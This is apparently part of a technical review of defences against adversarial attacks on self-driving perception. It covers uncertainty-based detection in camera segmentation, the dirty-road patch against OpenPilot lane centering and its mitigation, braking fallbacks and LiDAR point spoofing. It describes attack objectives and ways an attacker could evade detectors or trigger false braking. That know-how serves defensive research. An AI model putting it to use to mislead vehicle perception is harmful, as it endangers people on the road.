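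Given the evidence so far, single-run entropy is a sensible baseline, and an engineer should use a score that takes more computation only if it better detects attacks on their own model. An ensemble makes this comparison easy, because the engineer can calculate the entropy of the average, the average entropy, the mutual information and the variance from the same five outputs with almost no extra computation. By logging all four, the engineer can also see whether an attack lowers a score, which an alarm triggered only by high values would miss.

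## Detecting tampered camera images in semantic segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so every pixel also has its own uncertainty score. These scores form a heatmap, which on many attacked frames looks plainly different from that of a clean frame. An attack detector has to turn the heatmap into a single decision about the frame. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) proposed a simple way to do this. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) then tested it on more networks and attacks, and is probably the fullest published test of the idea.

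### From a heatmap to one decision

The segmentation model first runs once on the image as usual. The software computes the normalised entropy, the variation ratio and the probability margin from the class probabilities at each pixel. It then averages these three measures and the probability of each class over the image, which gives three features plus one per class. Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset used in the test, has 19 classes in its standard form, so a frame of 512 × 1024 pixels yields 22 features.

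The mean class probabilities reflect how much of the scene the model assigns to each class. If an attack makes the model label half of a street as "vegetation", these features change even when the model is confident about every pixel. But they also vary between clean scenes. A low average probability for "pedestrian" could mean that an attack has made the model miss the pedestrians or that the street is empty.

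Maag and colleagues compared several ways to decide from this information whether an image has been tampered with. The simplest compares only the mean entropy with a threshold.

Other methods learn from clean images alone. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the feature lists of clean images and flags anything outside it. A related method fits a Gaussian distribution to the clean features and raises an alarm when

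$$(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu) > c$$

where *f* is the feature list of the new image, *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of the clean features, and *c* sets the size of the permitted region, which is an ellipsoid. Suppose the mean entropy of clean images averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Considering this feature alone, a frame at 0.16 and a frame at 0.04 are equally suspicious, because both lie three standard deviations from the mean.

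The third approach learns from clean and attacked images together. It is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w \cdot f)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *s* is near 1 for attacked images and near 0 for clean ones, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. (Maag and colleagues use the probability that an image is clean, which is 1 − *s*.)

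All the attacked training images came from a single weak attack, FGSM with *ε* = 2, aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability. Maag and colleagues assumed that training on a weak attack would make the classifier sensitive to subtle signs. They left this attack out of the evaluation so that they tested the classifier only on attacks absent from its training data, as would happen if a real attacker used an unfamiliar method.

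The last option feeds the whole entropy heatmap, without averaging it, to a small neural network with two convolutional layers, which can learn where in the image the uncertainty lies. The network trains on the same weak attack.

None of these methods changes the segmentation model or runs it a second time. They need only its class probabilities.

### Five networks and a range of attacks

The test covered three convolutional networks (PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+) and two transformers (SETR and SegFormer). Convolutional networks build up their description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers let distant regions influence each other directly. On clean Cityscapes images, the five networks scored between 77.0% and 82.3% in mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the area where the prediction and the truth agree on that class,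 divided by the area that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

Maag and colleagues used several attacks from image classification, including FGSM and its iterated version. They set *ε* to 4, 8 and 16, for which the iterated version took 5, 10 and 20 steps of one brightness level each. They ran both attacks untargeted, where any wrong class counts as a success, and targeted at the least likely class. They also ran PGD and two attacks suited to segmentation, ALMA prox and DAG. ALMA prox searches for much smaller perturbations than FGSM or PGD.

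Other attacks were meant to produce a believable but false scene. In several, the target output was the segmentation of a different street, taken from a Cityscapes training image. Others deleted a class, for example by relabelling every car or every pedestrian as road. A subtler attack deleted pedestrians by giving each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, with the aim of leaving the rest of the map unchanged.

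This last attack, DNNM, and one of the scene-copying attacks, SSMM, use universal perturbations, so they suit an intruder on the vehicle's network better than the other attacks tested.

Maag and colleagues measured the damage from an attack as the share of pixels with a wrong label. This share was often lower for the transformers than for the convolutional networks, and SegFormer tended to resist attacks better than SETR. Attacks that copied another scene caused wrong labels in only about 50% of pixels, probably because roads and buildings occupy similar places in most street images, so much of the false map happened to be correct.

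### Detection results

Averaged over the attacks and networks, the attack detectors classified 89.36% of images correctly at the best threshold. The average hides large differences between attacks, as the results for DeepLabv3+ show:

| Attack on DeepLabv3+ | Detection | Explanation offered by Maag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with growing *ε* | Improves with *ε* | Weak attacks change fewer pixels |
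| FGSM aimed at the least likely class | Better than untargeted FGSM | Larger changes in uncertainty |
| Iterated FGSM, untargeted | Poor | Few classes, in large confident regions |
| Copying a scene with ALMA prox or DAG | Good | The false scene has very uncertain areas |
| Copying a scene with PGD or SSMM | Weaker | Large areas of the false scene are confident |
| Deleting cars or pedestrians | AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00 | None given |

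In the 2023 test, the classifier trained on attacked images reached 96.89% accuracy at its best threshold on DNNM pedestrian deletion. This is surprising because class-deletion attacks are supposed to change only a few pixels.

In that test, DeepLabv3+ mislabelled about 7% of pixels on clean images and around 15% under the deletion attack. Pedestrians rarely fill 8% of a street scene, so the attack presumably disturbed the labels of many other pixels too, which may have made it easier to detect. An attack that removed only the pedestrians might be much harder to detect.

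The attack also stopped pushing a pixel towards the desired class once that class reached a probability of 0.75. A pixel with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for two of the 19 classes has a normalised entropy of 0.19, compared with 0.02 for a pixel split 0.99 to 0.01. The rule may therefore have left moderately uncertain pixels. It cannot be the whole explanation, because SSMM used the same rule in the 2023 test and was among the harder scene-copying attacks to detect in the later test.

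### When the attack makes the map more confident

Untargeted iterated FGSM severely damaged the segmentation, but the attack detectors performed badly on it. The attacked maps contained only a few classes, in large connected regions with little uncertainty inside them. In the heatmaps from the 2023 paper, only the borders between regions stand out, and the average uncertainty of the image is lower than in the clean version. Feng and colleagues found the same effect for PGD on small photographs.

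An alarm triggered only by high mean entropy would miss such an image, but Maag and Fischer point out that the drop could reveal the attack. A one-class method can in principle detect the drop, since its region of normal values has a lower bound as well as an upper one.

Logistic regression has more trouble because it gives each feature a single weight. If it learns in training that high entropy indicates tampering, it treats low entropy as a sign that the image is clean. The mean class probabilities could still reveal the attack, since a map with only three classes is unusual for a street scene. But the one-class methods and the heatmap network did not solve the problem either. The drop in uncertainty probably overlaps with normal variation between scenes, such as the difference between a crowded junction and an empty road.

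### Training on clean images or on attacks

An attack detector trained only on clean images doesn't require assumptions about what an attack looks like, but it flags any unusual image because it can't distinguish signs of an attack from other unusual features. A classifier trained on attacks learns this distinction, but only for the attacks in its training set.

On DeepLabv3+, the plain entropy threshold did well, and the attack-trained methods often did best. In the 2023 tests, the entropy threshold often beat both clean-only methods, although it used only one feature and they used all of them. Extra features can hurt a clean-only method if they vary a lot between ordinary scenes, because its boundary must be wide enough to include that variation.

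On DDRNet, by contrast, the clean-only methods beat the attack-trained ones. Maag and colleagues conclude that the weak FGSM attack carried little information about the other attacks on that network. On the two transformers, the logistic regression was clearly the best method, although detection was worse overall. This is partly because the transformers are more resistant to attack, and an attack that changes fewer labels also leaves fewer traces. Poor detection matters less if the attack did little harm, but an attack that changes the labels of only a few pixels can still be harmful, since those pixels could show a child in the road.

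So an engineer can't assume that the ranking on one network will hold on another, even for the same dataset and attacks. Training on only one attack also seems unwise. Maag and colleagues acknowledge that a more varied training set would improve the results, but say they used a single attack to imitate an attacker whose method is unknown.

The gap between the two approaches was much wider in a test by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*. Their attack detector works directly on camera images and does not use a perception model's uncertainty, so the results bear on the choice of training data and not on uncertainty scores. They simulated three attacks on the cameras of a car in CARLA, a driving simulator:

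- blur, as from sound waves that disturb the camera's image stabiliser
- coloured stripes, as from electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits
- faint noise that makes an object detector report ghost objects

The attacks were well worth detecting. With every frame blurred, the driving score of one driving system fell from 100 to 0.13.

Kernel PCA, an anomaly detection method that learns how clean images normally vary, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the blur, about 0.63 on the stripes, and 0.5 on the ghost-object noise, which is no better than guessing. It flagged every striped frame only because it also flagged about 99% of the clean ones. Sahu and colleagues' network, which compares three overlapping camera views and two successive moments, made no errors on 4,450 test samples. However, it had trained on 11,210 samples that included all three attacks, and the test data differed from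 the training data only in the route driven. The result shows that the three simulated attacks are easy to recognise once a network has seen them, but it doesn't show how the network would handle a fourth.

*AEGIS* has the same limitation. Its AUROC of 0.921 comes from classifying small photographs, not from segmentation, and its training data included every type of attack in the test. Of the evaluations described here, Maag and colleagues' is closest to what a vehicle would face, because the test attacks were new to the classifier. But most of them were related to the training attack, since nearly all attacks in this field follow the gradient of a loss.

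### How far to trust the 89%

Maag and colleagues tried 40 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 and reported the highest accuracy among them. Choosing a threshold this way requires knowing which images were attacked, and an engineer setting up an alarm does not have that information for future attacks. The best threshold can also differ between attacks, but a vehicle has to use one threshold for all of them. The 89.36% is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy these classifiers would have achieved on the same images with a threshold fixed in advance.

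Accuracy also combines missed attacks and false alarms, which have very different consequences. If half of the test images are attacked, an accuracy of 89.36% could come from a detection rate of about 84% with a false alarm rate of 5%, or from a detection rate of about 94% with a false alarm rate of 15%. Maag and colleagues also report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%, which is more useful because an engineer can set the threshold for it from clean images alone. But 5% is still far too high for an alarm that makes a car brake on a single frame, since a camera that delivers 20 frames a second would cause one false alarm per second on average.

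The dataset could not have supported a much stricter test. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images, so one false alarm gives a rate of 0.2%. The images come from three German towns and were recorded by day in fair weather. Maag and colleagues used cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on four-fifths of the images and predicts the rest, repeating this until every image has been predicted. The classifier had therefore probably trained on other clean images from the same towns. A frame taken at night or in heavy rain could well produce uncertainty outside the range that such a classifier classifies as normal.

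The perturbations were digital. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that noise computed for one image stops working when the angle or lighting changes, whereas an attacker can print a patch and place it in the scene. A patch can also make a segmentation model mislabel pixels outside the patch.

Maag and Fischer's 2023 test included a patch that its designers had optimised to keep working as the viewpoint changes, but they applied it to recorded images. They trained the classifier on one network's outputs and tested it on another network of similar accuracy. Detection was weaker on DDRNet than on BiSeNet, another fast segmentation network. The patch also did less damage on DDRNet, where the share of wrong pixels was 36 percentage points lower. Neither paper gives a detection rate for printed patches in front of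 a real camera.

Both papers also assume that the attacker may know everything about the segmentation model but nothing about the attack detector. The detector would be hard to keep secret, however. Maag and Fischer have published their code, so only the trained weights and the threshold would be unknown, and an attacker with a copy of the segmentation model could train a similar classifier. A later section covers what an attacker could do with that classifier.

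### A 2026 study of robotic perception

Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, set out to detect attacks on segmentation for robots. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image networks with 18 and 50 layers, and the title and abstract might lead an engineer to expect detection rates. The clearest numbers are about something else, namely how much FGSM damages a segmentation model:

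| FGSM strength *ε* | Pixels labelled correctly | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 78% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 61% | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 49% | 0.10 |

The score of 1.00 at *ε* = 0 suggests that the reference was the model's own output on clean images, not human labels, because no segmentation model is perfect on clean street images. If so, the table measures how far the attack moves the output from the clean one. Several classes disappear from the output altogether. If *ε* is on a scale where full brightness is 1, the first step of 0.02 is about five levels out of 255.

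The study gives no AUROC, detection rate or false alarm rate for the attack detector on attacked images. It gives accuracy during training, but those figures are hard to interpret. Over the first ten rounds of training, validation accuracy is always 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which would fit a validation set of about three images. In most of those rounds, the recall averaged over the classes is 0.5, the score of a two-class classifier that always gives the same answer.

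The way the classifier was built also raises doubts. Sharawy and colleagues trained an output layer with 102 classes, then made the two-class version by copying its first two rows. Unless those two classes were "clean" and "attacked", the copied layer has learned some other distinction. The study also lists entropy and density scores as possible ways to detect attacks but doesn't report how well they worked. It supports the claim that small perturbations can ruin a segmentation map, but it provides almost no evidence that anyone can detect them.

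### Comparing the outputs of two camera models

An alternative to measuring one model's uncertainty is to compare two models that do different tasks. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, paired an object detector, which outputs boxes, with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap by at least a set amount, such as 50%. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes with a matching outline and the share of outlines with a matching box. The method flags an image as possibly attacked when this score is low. For example, if 6 of 10 boxes match 6 of 8 outlines, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

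The experiments used 1,000 images from BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and 40 steps of PGD at *ε* = 16 against each of six object detectors and five segmentation models. The AUROC was above 0.85 for all 30 pairs of an object detector and a segmentation model, above 0.95 for most pairs, and 0.999 for the best ones.

The best pairs of models had similar architectures, even though an attack on one model transfers more readily to a similar one. Similar models agree closely on clean images, so an attack can reduce their agreement by a large amount. A perturbation computed for one object detector cut its average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 and that of a related segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models produced different numbers of false objects in different places. Unrelated models agreed less on clean images and the attack transferred less between them, so the consistency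 scores of clean and attacked images were closer together.

These AUROC values are higher than most that uncertainty scores have achieved, and the method needs no attacked images for training. A fair comparison would need to test both on the same images and attacks. Chen and colleagues used a strong perturbation (*ε* = 16) and found that detection got worse as *ε* shrank. When they tested an attacker who knows about the check and tries to make the two outputs agree, the AUROC fell to 0.95. The check should also miss forged stop signs like Peri and Wool's, because both models would report them.

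### Disagreement among object detectors

Measuring disagreement among object detectors can take a lot of computing. For each frame, *AdROD* generates ten detectors with slightly different weights and gives each one a differently scrambled version of the image. It trains only on clean images. In a test with a patch that hides stop signs, the attack succeeded on 72.8% of frames against the undefended model. Varying only the weights reduced this to 61.3%, and also varying the scrambling reduced it to 19.5%.

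That last figure comes from keeping every box that any of the ten detectors reported, including their mistakes, which lowered average precision on clean images from 0.562 to 0.424. When *AdROD* used the disagreement between detectors to decide which low-confidence boxes to keep, and merged the result with the original model's output, average precision recovered to 0.541 with no loss of protection. Using disagreement to recover a hidden object is more useful to a planner than raising an alarm about the whole frame.

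The original model ran at 66.9 frames per second on an embedded computer of the kind used in vehicles, while the ten-detector version ran at 5.4. A second version of *AdROD* therefore leaves the ensemble off most of the time. A tracker follows each object, and if one vanishes abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames, the software runs the generated detectors one after another until the object reappears. This version averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. In outdoor tests with physical patches, the attack succeeded on 5.8% of frames.

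That version runs the ensemble when a tracked object disappears, rather than in response to an uncertainty score, so the compute-heavy measurement of disagreement happens only after a lighter check has flagged a missing object. But this works only if the tracker has already detected the object at least once. If a patch hides a stop sign from the moment it comes into view, the tracker registers no disappearance and the ensemble stays off.

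## Using a confidence drop in lane keeping, and what the vehicle does next

The segmentation tests ended once the attack detector had classified the image. A moving car must still steer and choose a speed after an alarm, even if its main source of information about the road is the camera under attack. Two papers from 2021 address this problem for OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. OpenPilot includes automated lane centering, which steers the car along the middle of its lane while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

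### A road patch disguised as dirt

The attack in both papers comes from *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020). The attacker poses as a road worker and sticks a printed patch on the road, like those that cover cracks. In the main tests, the patch was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. The print looks like ordinary grey stains and is always darker than the lane markings. The attacker redraws any lane lines that the patch covers.

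Misleading the perception model on a single frame achieves almost nothing, because the car limits how quickly the steering can change. At 45 mph, one bad frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to work on many frames in a row, and the car's swerve changes what the camera records in each new frame. Sato and colleagues handled this by simulating the car's motion, warping recorded images to match its new position, and following the gradient over the whole sequence. Their objective is, in simplified form,

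$$\sum_{t}\sum_{d}\rho_t'(d)$$

where *ρ*ₜ is the path the car would follow after frame *t* and *ρ*ₜ′(*d*) is the slope of that path at point *d* ahead of the car. Pushing this sum up or down bends the path to one side or the other. A further term keeps the stains faint.

An attack counted as successful if it moved the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, at least 97.5% of attacks using digital patches succeeded, in 0.9 seconds on average. A printed patch on a 1:12 scale model road produced a steering angle of 24.5°, close to the planned 23.4°, but nobody drove a real car over a full-size patch.

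### Lane confidence falls before the car swerves

For each frame, OpenPilot's perception model gave 192 points along each of the two lane lines, with a standard deviation for every point and a confidence for each line. It also gave a predicted path, an estimate of where the car should go that draws on earlier frames.

In *WIP* ("work in progress"), Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) connected OpenPilot to the driving simulator LGSVL and recorded these outputs as the car approached a patch. The confidence of both lane lines fell sharply after the car had travelled about 30 metres, before it reached the patch at about 40 metres and before it started to drift. In runs with no patch, or with one too weak to work, confidence stayed almost level.

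At 20 m/s, the speed in the later tests, ten metres gives half a second of warning. If the patch then needs another 0.9 seconds to push the car out of its lane, as in the original attack, the total is 1.4 seconds, less than the driver's 2.5. A warning light would therefore probably come too late, and the software has to respond by itself.

The car's existing warnings and emergency brake may not help either. Sato and colleagues fed the attack's false lane data to OpenPilot in a real Toyota Camry, which hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten trials. The lane departure warning never went off, because it used the same lane model as the steering. The collision warning came on in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake did not activate in any.

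### How the stock planner made the error worse

OpenPilot already used lane confidence, but in a way that helped the attacker. Its planner took a weighted average of the lane lines and the predicted path. In simplified form, with *c* as the lane confidence:

$$p_{\text{desired}} = c \cdot p_{\text{lanes}} + (1-c) \cdot p_{\text{predicted}}$$

Relying more on the predicted path when confidence falls is sensible on a road with worn markings, where the model can't locate the lines but can still estimate roughly where the road goes. On the dirty patch, however, the predicted path was also bent. Suppose that at some distance ahead the middle of the detected lane is 0.2 metres too far left and the predicted path is 1 metre too far left. With a confidence of 0.9, the planner aims 0.28 metres too far left. If the confidence drops to 0.2, it aims 0.84 metres too far left, although neither estimate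 has changed.

In the frame Liang and colleagues show, the lane lines also bend left, so relying on them would not have removed the error, and the weighting made it larger. A fallback is useful only if the attack has damaged it less than the output it replaces, and here the same network produced both from the same image.

### From the alarm to steering and speed

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, turned the observation into a complete response. They first combine the two lane confidences into one:

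$$c = c_L + c_R - c_L c_R$$

If the lines have confidences of 0.3 and 0.4, *c* is 0.58. This formula gives a low value only when both confidences are low. With 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 0.91, so an attack that disturbed only one line would barely lower *c*.

When *c* falls below a threshold, the software switches to a second perception network that also estimates epistemic uncertainty, using 20 Monte Carlo dropout runs. For each lane point, it adds the epistemic variance to the predicted (aleatoric) variance, as described earlier for box positions. The whole process runs at about 20 frames a second.

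The software then moves each lane line inwards by one standard deviation. If the model places the left line 1.8 metres from the car with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the bounded line is 1.5 metres away. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two bounded lines converge ahead of the car and usually cross. The planner treats the roughly triangular area between them as safe.

Next, the planner computes a path between the bounded lines *p*<sub>L</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> and mixes it with the stock path:

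$$p_{\text{desired}} = (1-c)\,(w_L p_L + w_R p_R) + c \cdot p_{\text{stock}}, \qquad w_L = \frac{S_R}{S_L + S_R}, \quad w_R = \frac{S_L}{S_L + S_R}$$

*S*<sub>L</sub> and *S*<sub>R</sub> are the sums of the standard deviations along each line, so the more certain line gets the larger weight. When confidence is low, the planner now shifts weight to the bounded lanes, whereas the stock planner would have shifted it to the predicted path.

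The weights can shift the path toward the more certain line, a side effect that an engineer should check. Suppose both bounded lines are 1.5 metres from the middle of the lane at some point, but the left line has three times the total uncertainty of the right one. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the path between the lines runs 0.75 metres to the right of the middle. In the original attack, a shift of about that distance counted as leaving a highway lane. Mixing in the stock path may reduce the shift, but an attacker who could make only one line uncertain might still use this rule to push the car sideways.

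The software also stores its output from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds of driving, and during an alarm it uses the most confident one. This helps with a brief disturbance. But the patch in the example run was 96 metres long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at 20 m/s, so after the first 0.35 seconds every stored frame would come from the attack. The published procedure also doesn't adjust the stored lane points for how far the car has moved since that frame, which could be 6 metres at that speed.

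To restrain the steering, Jiao and colleagues change the costs in the controller, which repeatedly chooses the steering commands with the lowest total cost over the next stretch of road. One cost is $e^{-(p_L - y)}$, where *y* is the car's sideways position, and a matching cost applies on the right. With the left line 1.5 metres away, this term is 0.22. If uncertainty moves the bounded line to 0.5 metres away, it rises to 0.61, which discourages steering left. The hard limit on the steering angle is 50°, and the paper doesn't give a tighter limit for use during an alarm.

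Finally, the car brakes towards a set minimum speed while confidence remains low. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react travels 50 metres before touching the wheel at 20 m/s, but only 25 metres at 10 m/s.

### Errors in the printed pseudocode

The paper's pseudocode contradicts its text. The procedure for the desired path returns the stock OpenPilot path if confidence is *below* the threshold, and uses the bounded lanes otherwise. The text says several times that low confidence should activate the bounded lanes, and the argument makes sense only that way, so the text is the better guide. The condition is reversed in both the preprint and the published version.

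When the published pseudocode selects the most confident of the seven stored frames, it also replaces the current confidence with that frame's value, before the check for whether to brake. This delays braking until all seven frames are below the threshold, about 0.3 seconds after the first low frame. The preprint by Jiao and colleagues replaces only the lane points, so braking starts at once. But its speed command takes the smaller of the reduced speed and the minimum speed, when it should take the larger, as the published version does.

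The text and the pseudocode also differ on when the second network runs. In the text, it starts after an alarm, but the pseudocode runs dropout on every frame, which takes far more computing in normal driving.

### How much the response helped

One test used images from comma2k19, a set of recorded drives, and a simple motion model to calculate where the car would have gone. On a straight four-lane highway at 20 m/s, the attack pushed the stock system more than 1.5 metres off course. The new response reduced the largest deviation by about 66.8%, and part of that reduction came from storing recent frames. The recording fixed the car's speed, so the test could not measure the effect of braking.

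The other test ran in LGSVL, where steering and braking both affect the next camera image. Jiao and colleagues varied where the patch began and what share of its pixels the attacker could change. The table shows how much the response reduced the sideways deviation compared with stock OpenPilot:

| Start of patch | A quarter of pixels changed | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 61% | 55% | 66% | 59% |
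| 80 m | 66% | 77% | 91% | 67% |
| 120 m | 66% | 72% | 82% | 76% |

The paper rounds this down to an improvement of 55% to 90%. The twelve values average 70%, and only two are above 77%. Stock OpenPilot deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to leave the lane, while the modified system deviated by 0.1 to 0.4 metres. A deviation of 0.4 metres keeps the car in its lane on a highway, but on a local road it would still count as a successful attack by the 0.285-metre standard.

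These are good results for the response as a whole, but the alarm remains largely untested. The paper gives no threshold, detection rate or false alarm rate. On the clean highway recording, the modified system stayed in the middle of the lane, but a straight highway is an easy case. Faded lines, snow, roadworks and junctions could all lower lane confidence without an attack. The simulator results also don't separate the effect of the bounded lanes from that of slowing down.

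### Would confidence fall under another attack?

The confidence drop is a side effect of the dirty road patch, whose objective rewards a bent path and has no term for confidence. Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the lane model completely and can use its gradient. Lane confidence is another output of that model, so such an attacker could add a term that rewards high confidence. The extra term might weaken the attack by leaving less freedom to bend the path, but the 2021 experiments didn't test this. A later section covers attacks that lower uncertainty on purpose.

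Other ways of misleading lane keeping need no optimised pattern. In the simulated tests of *LanEvil* (2024), ordinary-looking road damage made OpenPilot deviate by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds for 92.31% of frames. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) cast bright strips of light onto a miniature road, and OpenPilot took them for lane boundaries. Dirt and damage make the markings harder to read, so they could plausibly lower the model's confidence. But a bright strip with clean edges looks like a clear lane line in the wrong place, so the model could well be confident about it.

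According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*, lateral planning has been completely end-to-end since version 0.9.6, meaning that the model directly predicts how sharply the car should turn. OpenPilot therefore no longer uses the weighted average of lanes and path that an attacker could exploit or a defender could repair. An alarm for a current version would need an uncertainty score for the predicted curvature, and the 2021 results don't show how such a score would behave on a dirty road patch.

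### Uncertainty in end-to-end steering

Earlier research on end-to-end steering had tried to use uncertainty as a warning, though not of attacks. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) trained networks to predict a steering angle directly from a camera image and ran them in a simple simulator at about 15 mph. One network output the angle as a number, and the other output a probability for each of 200 intervals of 0.25°. They ran each frame through the network 128 times with dropout, which an ordinary desktop computer could do at the simulator's six frames a second.

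They then labelled 200 images by hand as safe or unsafe, depending on whether a straight line at the predicted angle would leave the road. The first network's variance separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64, while the second network's mutual information reached 0.77. Both AUROCs are for separating unsafe images from safe ones, not tampered images from clean ones.

Mutual information also tended to peak a few seconds before a crash. It predicted crashes best about three seconds ahead, where one threshold caught 73% of them with a false alarm rate of 28%. Three seconds would be enough for a driver to react, unlike the half second in the OpenPilot case. But that false alarm rate is even less suitable for automatic braking than the 5% in the segmentation tests. The crashes also happened on a simulated track, and no attacker was involved.

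A follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), compared three ways of estimating the uncertainty of such controllers and calibrated the scores for collision avoidance. It also estimated the probability that the car would stay safe over a limited period in a given scenario. That probability is better suited to a fallback than a raw score because it concerns the outcome of the drive rather than the spread of one steering prediction.

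More recent planners can use confidence without a separate alarm. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, can use the confidence of its speed classifier when controlling the car. For example, a controller could average the candidate speeds by their probabilities. If the model gave 60% to 8 m/s and 40% to stopping, the car would aim for 4.8 m/s and so begin slowing before stopping became the most probable option. This avoids a sudden switch at a threshold, but it affects only speed, and a dirty road patch attacks the steering. Attackers can also target a planner's scores. *Off the Rails* (2026) does this with patches aimed at the part of a planner that ranks candidate trajectories.

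### Making the car brake for nothing

If a car brakes when confidence is low, an attacker has a new option, which is to trigger the braking. This is probably easier than bending the predicted path in a chosen direction, which takes careful optimisation over many frames. The attacker only has to make the lane lines hard to read, for instance by covering them with dirt. The low confidence would then be correct, so a better uncertainty score wouldn't help. Stock OpenPilot would have followed the predicted path, which may have been fine, so in this case the defence causes the harm.

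How much harm results depends on the fallback. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.5 m/s² as the strongest braking that OpenPilot's safety check allows. Two seconds of that slows a car from 20 to 13 m/s. A driver behind who needs 2.5 seconds to react would lose about 11 metres of the gap before starting to brake. Sato and colleagues note that an emergency stop can't protect the car from other vehicles that fail to yield in time. In their trials, the car hit the boxes and Toyota's emergency brake did nothing. They suspect this is because the brake activates only when a collision is extremely likely, which avoids mistaken braking in normal traffic.

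The response can be milder than emergency braking. Changing how the planner weights the lanes does little harm if the alarm is false, since on a clean road the bounded lanes should lead to much the same path. Easing off the accelerator is also fairly safe. Hard braking needs stronger evidence, such as low confidence that persists over several frames or radar detection of an obstacle.

The 2025 tests by Chen, Xiao and colleagues support the case for an independent sensor. They ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 in a simulator and added emergency braking, a check on the size of the control commands, and a simulated driver. They put errors like those that patches cause directly into the perception model's output, rather than showing the camera a patch. Basic safety mechanisms and human intervention could prevent more accidents than the machine-learning defence they tested for comparison, and whether the emergency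 brake had its own sensor made a large difference. Attacks on the steering remained hard to stop, although a highly alert driver did notably better.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues also found that safety measures can interfere with each other. Their simulated driver brakes without changing the steering after a collision warning, but steers back to the middle of the lane after a lane departure warning. If both warnings come at once, one must take priority. The researchers gave the emergency brake the highest priority and the command check the lowest. An uncertainty alarm that can slow the car also needs a place in that order, probably a low one, because it provides less information about the danger ahead than a sensor that has measured the distance to an obstacle.

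The fallback also needs a way to end. If the car stopped on a long patch, the camera would keep recording the same pattern, and confidence might never recover. The minimum speed in Jiao and colleagues' response avoids this by keeping the car moving until it has left the patch. But if the road itself is unreadable, driving on indefinitely at reduced speed isn't safe, so the driver would have to take over before long.

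## Detecting spoofed LiDAR points and weighting sensors by their uncertainty

An attack on the camera does less harm if the car can compare the image with a LiDAR point cloud. But attackers can spoof the LiDAR too. Researchers have used uncertainty both to detect spoofed LiDAR data and to decide how much a car should rely on each sensor.

### Which areas the LiDAR can see

Suppose a roadside camera reports a pedestrian whom a passing car's LiDAR has not detected. If a parked van blocks the LiDAR's view of that spot, the disagreement is expected, but if the view is clear, someone may have erased the pedestrian from the point cloud. To distinguish these cases, the software needs a map of the LiDAR's field of view, the area it can see at that moment. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) studies how false points corrupt this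 map and whether a neural network could produce a better one.

Ray tracing, a classical method, finds the farthest LiDAR point in each horizontal direction and marks everything up to that distance as visible. Another method, the concave hull, draws a tight boundary around all the points. Both treat every point as genuine. If a wall stands 12 metres away, one false point at 40 metres in the same direction makes ray tracing mark 28 metres of hidden ground as visible. The software would then flag a possible attack when the LiDAR didn't detect objects behind the wall.

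The simulated attacker could add up to 150 false points, in dense clusters or spread across the scene. This is a modest attack. *ATLAS*, a benchmark for LiDAR spoofing (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), lists earlier attacks that injected 140, 4,200 and, using electromagnetic interference, 16,000 points. Even so, 100 to 150 false points reduced the precision of the classical methods by 18% to 60%. Precision here is the share of the area marked as visible that really is visible.

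### From a point cloud to flagged cells

The Duke method treats the task as segmentation with two classes, visible and hidden:

1. The software projects the points onto a map seen from above and discards those that are very far away or very high up, such as treetops.
2. It divides the map into a square grid and counts the points in each cell. The map extends 75 metres in each direction, so a grid of 512 by 512 has cells about 0.3 metres wide.
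3. A segmentation network called a UNet predicts the probability that the LiDAR can see each cell. Cells above a threshold, such as 0.7, count as visible.
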